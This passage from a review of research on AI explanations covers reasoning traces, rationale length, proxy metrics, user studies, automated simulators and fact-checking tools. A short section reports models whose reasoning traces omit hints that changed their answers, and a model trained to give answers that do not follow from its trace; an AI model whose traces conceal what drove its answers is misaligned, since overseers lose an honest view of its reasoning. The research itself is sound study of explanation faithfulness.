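| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (low is good) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (low is good) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (low is good) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

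Raw traces did worst on every measure. Verifiably correct traces had the best ratings for clarity and the lowest mental demand, but the after-the-fact explanations took the least effort and the summaries caused the least frustration. The same team's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that the differences between raw traces and each of the other kinds were statistically significant on every measure except mental demand, where only the difference from the verifiably correct traces was significant.

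People gave the highest score for understanding why the model reached its conclusion, 4.86, to text that a program had assembled from the dataset. R1 hadn't used that text to reach an answer. These ratings therefore measure how clear and plausible the text is, not whether people learned how a model works. The verifiably correct traces were also only a sentence or two long, so the study can't separate the effect of correctness from that of brevity. People said they could anticipate the next steps, but nobody asked them to predict any.

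Bhambri and colleagues also used the same four kinds of text to train two Llama and two Qwen models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The resulting order was almost the reverse of the readers' ranking. Raw traces led to the most accurate answers in every model except Qwen3-8B, and the verifiably correct traces, which readers had liked best, led to the least accurate ones.

The traces used in training didn't even have to be correct. Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on traces that pointed to the wrong fact but ended in the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B then answered 63.9% of questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with correct traces (82.0% compared with 79.3%), as did both small models on a set of search-engine questions.

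After training on the wrong traces, the smallest Llama model wrote that the fact it needed about Hasratyan was a job at a Royal Air Force college, but then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. The example shows that a model can give a correct answer that doesn't follow from its trace. It doesn't show how often ordinary models do this, because the researchers had trained this one to do it.

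Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern on harder problems. They gave 125 high-school graduates exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. In 56.5% of cases, people said that the raw trace, which R1 wrote while working out its answer, had helped them understand how the AI reached it. The figure was 64.0% for summaries and 83.0% for explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to argue for the answer.

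People's feeling that they understood a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a raw trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of these judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw raw traces accepted 75.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw no explanation, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong answers (54.0% and 54.2%). The after-the-fact explanations fit the conclusion better, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones (58.0%).

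In a larger experiment comparing full traces and summaries, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) had 559 people use a model's help to answer ten questions like those in a law-school entrance test. Summaries increased trust but didn't improve performance compared with seeing only the model's answer. Full traces from an open-weight model made performance worse. People in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done.

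### What a trace leaves out

Even a reader who understood every step would miss an influence that the trace doesn't mention. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), 12 open-weight models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer, depending on the model. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, but either way the reader doesn't learn about the hint. It is unclear whether shorter traces leave out more. In an experiment described in NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias*, training two Qwen3 models to write shorter traces made them mention hints less often. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports the opposite, from experiments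 that included one of the same models.

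## How should an explanation's value to people be measured?

Which explanations look good depends partly on the measure. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest ratings on film reviews, although it hardly improved their predictions. Feng and colleagues' models still answered questions that had been cut to one word and no longer made sense to people. Researchers have to decide what counts as help before they can ask whether short rationales help people, and many choose a measure that doesn't involve people.

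### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations for the job the explanations are meant to support. Doctors might use them to make diagnoses, or students might get them as homework hints and take a test afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to also measure how much human-written explanations help with the same job, as a baseline.

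In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task. This costs less, and researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as time pressure. Shen and colleagues' guessing task and Hase and Bansal's prediction tests were both human-grounded. Ramírez and colleagues came closer to real use, because screening abstracts is work that people do.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead calculate a proxy, a number that stands in for the quality of the explanation, such as its length, sufficiency or overlap with human-marked words.

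Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but they also allow proxies when a method is immature or when such experiments would be unethical. One of their examples is a method that gives sparser explanations than its rivals. They note that this comparison assumes that "someone has run human experiments to show that the regularizer is appropriate". A regularizer is an extra term in a training objective, like Lei and colleagues' penalty for every word. Lei and colleagues introduced their penalty in 2016, six years before Shen and colleagues' experiment with readers.

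### What a proxy has to predict

A proxy is useful if it predicts a result that researchers would otherwise have to measure by testing people, and each proxy is meant to predict a different result.

Shorter rationales should take less time to read without making people's predictions worse, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lage and colleagues' timings suggest that word count may be a poor guide to reading time. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, readers' accuracy kept rising until they saw about 40% of the text.

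If sufficiency measures a rationale's value to people, it should predict how often they can recover the model's answer from the rationale alone. It clearly fails for extremely short rationales, since a model could answer the question about Tesla from the word "did", but a person learns nothing from that word. Sufficiency might still work for longer rationales, which give both the model and the reader some relevant information.

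Overlap with human-marked words should predict how well people can anticipate the model, but it can give a high score to a rationale that hides the model's mistake, because people mark evidence for the correct label. In the invented review about Iran, they would probably mark "Interesting", because the review is positive. A rationale of "Interesting" would then score well on overlap but lead a reader to expect a positive label, when the classifier's label was negative.

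To validate a proxy, researchers need explanations of varying quality, each scored by the proxy and tested with people. Nguyen did something like this by replacing highlighted words with random ones and recording how people's accuracy fell. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a much larger version, a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for the properties that make a method work on several tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

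Even a validated proxy can stop working once a method optimises for it. In ordinary rationales, sufficient words may usually be informative ones. But training a network to produce short, sufficient rationales rewards any selection that scores well, including the comma-and-full-stop code. So researchers should validate a proxy on explanations from methods trained to maximise it, as well as on ordinary ones.

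### How often researchers test people

Few papers on explainable AI report any test on people, though counts of those that do vary a lot. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

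This is probably an undercount, because a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. These counts came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 22. Because that 12% error rate is about as large as the share of papers with user studies, the true share could be quite different. The survey also left out conferences on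 human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and only four had run a user study.

The lack of human testing matters especially for short rationales. Suh and colleagues report that many papers without human tests imply, or even state, that their explanations are "intuitively obvious" because they are concise or use natural language. They note that a brief text in the reader's own language can still be confusing.

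A user study must also be well designed. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title, analysed 607 papers with user studies. Most of the studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Suh and colleagues found that many of the studies they read simply asked people whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new method with a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

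### Satisfied with an empty explanation

A placebic explanation sounds like a reason but contains no new information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used such explanations to test whether ratings differ between useful explanations and empty ones.

The researchers asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which each person in a scenario should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. Few participants knew much about this task. Each scenario described one person or a married couple, with their ages, expected lifespans and basic pension amounts. An online calculator supplied the best answers.

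Participants first practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age to file after each one. A third saw nothing else. Another third also got a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The rest got what Shymanski and colleagues call an actionable explanation, which gives people a rule they can reuse. For the same scenario, the explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without help, for bonus pay.

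| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice, years | Average error in the test, years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group did significantly better in the test than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Its lead over the group with no explanation was smaller and not quite significant (*p* = 0.07), although it earned significantly more bonus pay than either other group. This result is less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. The placebic group did no better than the group with no explanation.

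Yet people were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. Shymanski and colleagues narrowly ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.048). People's ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand tended to be higher for the actionable ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

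Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors thought the practice had prepared them better (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32). But they gave all their ratings at the end, after seeing their error and bonus on each test scenario. Someone who has just seen a good score may credit the explanations for it, regardless of what they contained.

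Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding of an AI system lower after taking a test on it. Ratings that people give before they have tried to use an explanation may therefore be too high.

The Social Security experiment was about learning a task, and the researchers wrote the explanations, so it doesn't show how often real methods produce empty ones. But empty explanations of language models are easy to imagine. For example, "The review is negative because its overall content expresses a negative opinion" is fluent and plausible, but it adds nothing for anyone who already knows the label.

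### Controls for a study with people

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, argued that comparing explanations with no explanation is a flawed test, since almost any explanation will make people more satisfied. In the Social Security experiment, however, the placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group without explanations. A sound study still needs to compare explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation, because the two comparisons measure different things.

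A group that sees no explanations shows how much people can predict from common sense and practice. This group should go through the same stages as the others. Hase and Bansal's study had no such group, so some of the gains it measured may come from repetition.

Comparing an explanation with a placebo shows whether the explanation's content helped. For rationales, the natural placebo is random text of the same length, which Shen and colleagues used in their experiment. People who read random text also improved by ten points between the shortest and longest versions.

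The test items should be new, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer on the text that it covers.

Researchers also have to choose test items on which the model is often wrong. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly, and a reader who knows nothing about the model judges 90% of them correctly too. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reader's own opinion will match the model's label this often:

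0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The reader seems to understand the model well but has only read the reviews. If the model is wrong on half of the test items, the same reader's score falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, the same as guessing. The drawback is that such a test is less realistic, since people would rarely meet so many errors in practice.

Finally, researchers should ask people how confident they are in each prediction and compare their confidence with their accuracy, because measuring confidence alone can make a harmful explanation look helpful. GPT-4's self-explanations, for example, made people more confident but hardly more accurate. Such explanations can do harm because people may stop checking the model's answers.

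### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Studies with all these controls are slow and expensive, so many researchers now replace the person with an automated simulator, a language model that makes the predictions. Poché and colleagues examined this practice in September 2026 by repeating and extending ConSim, an evaluation that some of them had helped create.

In their setup, the simulator has to predict a text classifier's labels. It first receives a description of the task and, in most conditions, 20 texts with the classifier's labels. Some versions of the prompt add explanations of those labels. The simulator then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts.

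Poché and colleagues tested four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters on six datasets, including film reviews, news, emotions and short biographies labelled by occupation. They compared three kinds of explanation: word-importance scores from LIME, free-text reasons written by another language model, and concepts, which are groups of related words extracted from the classifier's internal representations.

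The explanations made little difference. Concepts, the best kind, generally added one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without. Word scores helped only one simulator significantly, and the free-text reasons helped none.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly doing the classification task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels, including its mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from IMDB film reviews, which are labeled positive or negative. With only the task description and the names of the two labels, every simulator matched the reviews' true labels more than 90% of the time. But whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier's labels only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

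In another comparison, a simulator had to predict whether the classifier had labelled each biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method's main concept for dentists contained sensible words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another's contained "Scholarship" and "Professor", as evidence against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where the two disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

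On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 without seeing a single example or explanation. Reading the texts correctly can't account for all of this. Always giving the true label would score exactly 0.5, because the classifier was right on only half of the texts. To reach 0.7, a simulator must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Perhaps both models misclassify the same ambiguous texts, or some of the ground-truth labels are wrong. Either way, balancing right and wrong predictions doesn't fully remove the advantage of prior knowledge, at least when the reader is another language model.

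Another possibility is that the explanations contained little of use. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the simulators ignored the explanations. The gains were clearest on the hardest task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less. This fits their account but doesn't prove it.

ConSim hid the label names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1" and can't answer from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues found a flaw in this too, by testing an explanation that only names the predicted label, so that a prediction of "surgeon" gets the concept "surgeon". When the labels were visible, its score differed by only 0.002 from that of no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation, because it revealed what "Class_0" stood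 for and the simulator could then classify the texts itself. Removing the label names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, since "operating theatre" reveals "surgeon" nearly as well.

They recommend including a label-revealing explanation like this one as a baseline in any test with hidden labels. They also advise using several simulators, difficult or unfamiliar tasks, and many examples that the classifier gets wrong. They warn that larger simulators, or ones that reason before answering, might behave differently.

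These results are compatible with the larger gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models as predictors. In that study, the predictor saw an explanation of one record and then predicted the answer for a similar one, so the explanation was directly relevant. Poché and colleagues' simulators had to work out the classifier's general behavior from explanations of 20 unrelated texts.

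An older kind of automated test can also leak the label. Sun and colleagues train a model with the same architecture as the explained model to predict that model's labels, and they supply the important words in both training and testing. They consider this safe because the explanation contains only words from the input. But the choice of words can reveal a label even when the words mean nothing, as the punctuation code showed.

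### Do models and people agree?

A simulator that takes shortcuts could still be a good substitute for people if they took the same shortcuts. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth compared language models' predictions with those of their 28 volunteers on the same questions. They report that the model judge matched people's yes-or-no answers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them.

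Those figures equal the averages over the seven question types for GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two judges. The averages for the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, are lower, at 56.6% both with and without explanations. Chance agreement would be 50%, so neither judge came close to predicting an individual person's answers.

That may be too strict a test, because people don't always agree with each other. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations. If two of them made unrelated mistakes at that rate, they would give the same answer on only 0.614² + 0.386² = 53% of questions. A substitute should at least be helped by the same explanations as people are, but it doesn't need to copy individuals' answers.

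Hong and Roth's data show little sign of that. People gained most from explanations, six points, on questions that added a fact, while both judges gained least on those questions. GPT-4.1 improved by one to two points there, compared with about 15 to 25 on the other types. Some of this comes from the scoring, since the judges could decline to answer, and GPT-4.1 rarely declined on these questions in the first place. The human gains are also small enough to be noise. But a researcher using only the judges would have concluded that explanations are least useful where the volunteers seemed to benefit most.

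Automated simulators are therefore better for preparing a study with people than for replacing one. They can show with little effort whether a set of questions is too easy or whether an explanation gives away the answer.

### A fair test of rationale length

Nobody has yet run a test of rationale length with all of these controls. Such a test could have a current open-weight language model sort customer complaints of about 150 words into "urgent" and "can wait". It would use one fixed version of the model, with no randomness in its answers. The complaints should be newly written so that the model can't have seen them in training. Urgency is a matter of judgement, so readers would have to learn which kinds of complaint this model labels "urgent".

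A program builds three rationales for each complaint. It adds one word at a time, always the one that most raises the probability of the model's answer, and fills the gaps with random words from other complaints. Once the model gives the same answer in 95% of the fillings, the *k* words chosen so far approximate the shortest rationale. The program then adds more words in the same way to make rationales of 2*k* and 4*k* words. Each longer rationale therefore contains the shorter ones, unlike in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

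There are seven groups of participants. Three see the complaint with a rationale of *k*, 2*k* or 4*k* words highlighted, respectively. Three see random highlights with the same numbers of words, in about as many separate pieces. The last group sees no highlights. Each person stays in one group, because someone who had learned about the model from long rationales would use that knowledge on the short ones.

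Each person sees 20 complaints with the model's answers. After each one, they see an altered version without highlights and predict the model's new answer. Editors who haven't seen the rationales write the altered versions, and the researchers choose 20 of them. The model's answer changes in half of these and stays the same in the other half. Within each half, its new answer goes against most people's view of the complaint half the time. People who simply repeat the old answer or give their own opinion should therefore do little better than guessing.

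The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between the *k* and 4*k* groups. People also rate their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%, so that researchers can subtract accuracy directly from confidence. The software records how long they take.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs this many independent predictions:

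*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Hong and Roth's volunteers provide a rough starting point of 61.4%. To detect a rise of five points, to 66.4%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.237 + 0.223) / 0.05² ≈ 1,440

Twenty predictions from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (20 − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two predictions by the same person. If ρ is 0.05, which a pilot study would have to check, the factor is 1.95. With a starting accuracy of 61.4%, each group then needs about 2,810 predictions, or 141 people. If ρ is 0.10, each group needs 210 people. If ρ is 0.05 but the balanced questions lower the starting accuracy to 50%, each group needs 153 people, or 1,071 for all seven groups.

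That is about ten times as many people as took part in Shen and colleagues' experiment, but it would still be too few to detect small effects. Detecting a two-point gain, like the one Hong and Roth measured, would take about 900 people per group.

The random highlights are needed to interpret the result. If the 4*k* group beats the *k* group but random highlights show the same increase, people benefited from having more words highlighted, whichever words they were. Comparing the two increases involves four groups instead of two, so the margin of error is about 1.4 times as large, and the same 1,071 people could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more.

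## Can an explanation be brief, faithful and useful at once?

Several research teams have tried to make explanations that are short, accurate about the model and helpful to people. Most tested one or two of these qualities and assumed the rest.

### Phrases instead of words

Most methods score words one at a time, but the meaning of a phrase such as "made it worth it" isn't in any one of its words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide which words belong together. It deletes random combinations of these groups from a prompt, collects ten answers from the language model for each altered version, and estimates from the answers how much each group contributed. The user sees the whole text with the groups coloured by importance, so every highlighted phrase appears in context.

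The program also calculates a fidelity score. It deletes the highest-scoring groups first and tracks how quickly the model's answer changes, then starts with no words and adds the groups back in the same order. It counts the share of words deleted or added, not the share of groups, so a user can't improve the score just by making the groups bigger.

In one of Boyle and colleagues' examples, a restaurant serves only steak tartare and a customer doesn't want to eat raw meat. GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against the restaurant. When a user scored whole sentences, the two most important ones contained the relevant facts along with other details, so the user couldn't tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. Scoring phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately showed that they contributed strongly, and fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The explanation with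 shorter units was also more faithful and more informative, though this is a single example from the tool's developers.

In the user study, ten people grouped words for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Four machine-learning experts then compared some of these groupings with explanations from two automatic methods. For each of ten texts, the experts chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's logic and correctness. They chose the human-made grouping 64% of the time and the automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time. Random choice would have given each about 33%.

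This benefit is only a preference, based on about 40 choices in all, and the experts didn't have to predict what the model would do with another text. Boyle and colleagues included the fidelity score partly to stop users from settling on a grouping that confirms what they already believe, but we can't tell from the win rates whether the preferred explanations were also more faithful. Someone also has to do the grouping, and the four novices rated the tool's ease of use at only 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the six people with machine-learning experience.

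### Sentences instead of highlights

A self-explanation can supply the context that isolated words lack, but in 2023 the evidence that such text helped people was weak. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) examined whether explanations written by language models helped lay people answer questions, and called the usefulness of existing ones "far from satisfactory". Neither a model's accuracy nor the similarity of its explanations to reference explanations was a good guide to whether they helped people.

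Explanations tended to be more useful when they were concise and when they added new information. This correlation is some support for brevity, but wordy explanations may also be worse in other ways, so shortening them might not make them more useful.

The paper found that a better indicator is whether an explanation helps the reader with similar questions they haven't seen. It turned this into an automatic score and used it to train models to write more useful explanations, with little loss of accuracy. Since then, hints that Shu's team trained on human decisions have helped people, though perhaps by revealing the verdict. GPT-4's ordinary self-explanations, also tested since, barely helped Hong and Roth's volunteers.

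In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees mentioned cues such as contradictions, excessive detail and a lack of criticism. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which labelled each review as real or fake and explained why. In one explanation, it noted that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

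For each of six reviews, 166 people compared such an explanation with the review itself, with the words that mattered most to an older classifier highlighted in colour. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
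| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the sentences, but all six results are ratings, and people can rate an explanation highly even when it has no content. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, so people were probably giving much the same overall opinion several times rather than reporting six separate benefits.

Naveed and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and they argue that an explanation can make sense to people without being faithful. They used one prompt to request the kinds of reasons that people use and another to request a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". ChatGPT had labelled every review in the study correctly, so a persuasive explanation never led anyone to a wrong answer. If a label had been wrong, an equally persuasive explanation could have misled people.

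The sentences and the highlights also differed in more than format, because they explained two different models. In the published example, the highlighted review has no capital letters or punctuation, which makes it harder to read.

The explanations participants preferred weren't especially brief either. Some participants found them wordy or repetitive and suggested combining shorter text with a few highlights. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". That would be a sensible compromise, but the experiment didn't include it.

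### Naming the conflict behind a doubt

Fact-checkers often have to deal with sources that disagree. A certainty score of 31% doesn't help them find the disagreement. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE to do this. A language model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities *p* of these three answers:

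uncertainty = −Σ *p* ln *p*

With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.11. With 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.94, and the maximum is 1.10.

CLUE then uses the model's attention to find pairs of strongly linked phrases, for instance one from the claim and one from the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs into a prompt, and the original model generates an explanation of how they affect its certainty. A second version adds steering, which weakens the model's attention to all other words while it generates the explanation.

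Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input. They recorded how much the model's uncertainty changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention a word more often when it changes the uncertainty a lot, which would give a positive correlation. For three models and two datasets, the correlations were:

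| Method | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| CLUE | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.02 | 0.10 |

CLUE did better than the ordinary prompt in every case, but even its best correlation was weak. The models also didn't follow CLUE's selection closely. On health claims, Qwen2.5-14B's steered explanations mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs CLUE selected, and 53% of the pairs they did mention were ones CLUE hadn't selected.

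Sun and colleagues limited CLUE to three pairs to avoid long explanations, but they didn't test whether three was the right number for readers.

In a human evaluation of CLUE, 12 people ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each person saw ten of the claims and ranked three explanations for each, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time, and the ordinary one 28%. The 73% seems to combine both versions of CLUE. If so, random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, and with 120 rankings the standard error is about four points, so the result is compatible with no preference.

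The average ranks were also close. For helpfulness, they were 1.87 with steering, 1.89 without it and 2.03 for the ordinary prompt, where 1 is best. The participants' agreement about overall quality was between 0.002 and 0.16, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Any preference for CLUE was therefore slight at most. The participants judged the explanations, not the claims, so the study didn't test whether CLUE helps anyone check a fact.

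Sun's thesis describes a trade-off between the two versions, in which steering makes the explanations more faithful but less helpful. The average ranks don't support this, since the steered version ranked slightly higher on helpfulness. The other version ranked higher on overall quality, but by only 0.017 of a rank.

The thesis also covers G-TEx, which trains a model to write explanations with the help of the input words that mattered most to its answer. Its explanations were more faithful than those of a model with ordinary training, and people liked them slightly more, which is again a measure of preference.

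### The evidence or the explanation?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations of uncertainty on a task closer to real fact-checking. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with a language model's verdict and its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and said what they based their decision on.

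One group saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, produced with CLUE's method. Another saw explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes in the same window.

In early trials, people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI system. Warren and colleagues therefore switched from asking whether the claim was true to asking about the system's verdict, and limited people to five minutes per claim. People still reported using the evidence for 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation for 51.8%.

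| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported using the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

People who had an explanation were much less likely to open every document, but the explanations did not change how well they decided. In all three groups, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, or on their confidence or trust. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones.

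Explanations may therefore have saved some reading without measurably worsening people's decisions. But Warren and colleagues didn't include a group without access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved those decisions. As Sun acknowledges, having the documents at hand may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations and may have masked differences between them.

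It doesn't provide much evidence about brevity or faithfulness either. Warren and colleagues edited the explanations slightly, partly to make those for the same claim equally long, and the tests of CLUE's faithfulness don't cover the edited versions. Sun points out that the thesis measured faithfulness and usefulness separately, and recommends testing the same explanations for both.

One claim shows why phrases need their context. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. According to the uncertainty explanation, the phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in the evidence agreed with the claim and made the model less certain. But that phrase came from a sentence that began "No, a professor didn't say". The explanation may have correctly identified what lowered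 the model's certainty, but a reader who saw only the phrase, without the denial visible in the full document, would misunderstand the evidence.

Offering detail on request only works if people ask for it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to a system's sources. In their own study, only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. This may be because the boxes were easier to reach than an outside web page, but the participants were also paid to evaluate each verdict. People using a chatbot in a hurry might open far fewer documents.

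### One step at a time

Changing how a long explanation is displayed can also make it easier to use without removing anything. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with worked solutions to school maths problems. Each of 125 students checked ten solutions in one of four formats and identified the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

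The plain format showed the whole solution as text. The other three presented the same reasoning in highlighted text, simplified code or a diagram. All three had buttons for moving through the reasoning, kept the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
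|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Unlike the results for CafGa and fake reviews, this is a measured improvement in what people could do. But the scores for judging whether solutions were correct need some caution, because nine in ten solutions contained an error. Someone who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is better evidence because it is hard to do by guessing, and people did this significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text.

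The time savings are less certain, since none of the differences between individual formats was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues also give the same test result for accuracy, for finding the step and for time (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004), so at least two of these are probably copying errors.

The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing one step at a time from the effects of the summary, the colours or the layout. Breaking up the text may not be essential, since the code format didn't hide the later steps and did about as well as the interactive text. Reorganising an explanation also doesn't always help. In the experiment by Lim, Shin and Hong, people found far fewer errors when a plan came before the reasoning than when they saw a plain sequence of steps.

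Faithfulness wasn't part of the test, since other researchers had planted the errors in the solutions.

### Fitting the length to the task

How much an explanation should show depends on what the reader has to do. Someone screening scientific abstracts already has the text, and a highlight may be enough to find the relevant passage. Someone checking a calculation needs every step, because the mistake could be in any of them. Someone predicting a model's next answer needs to know what would change it, which a list of sufficient words leaves out. According to Sun, an explanation in education may have to show which grading criteria a student's answer meets, and one in medicine may have to connect a patient's history with the possible diagnoses and the remaining uncertainty.

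None of these experiments varied only the length of the explanation people saw. Sun and colleagues suggest that studies with professional fact-checkers could vary the number of phrase pairs and try compact explanations that expand on request.

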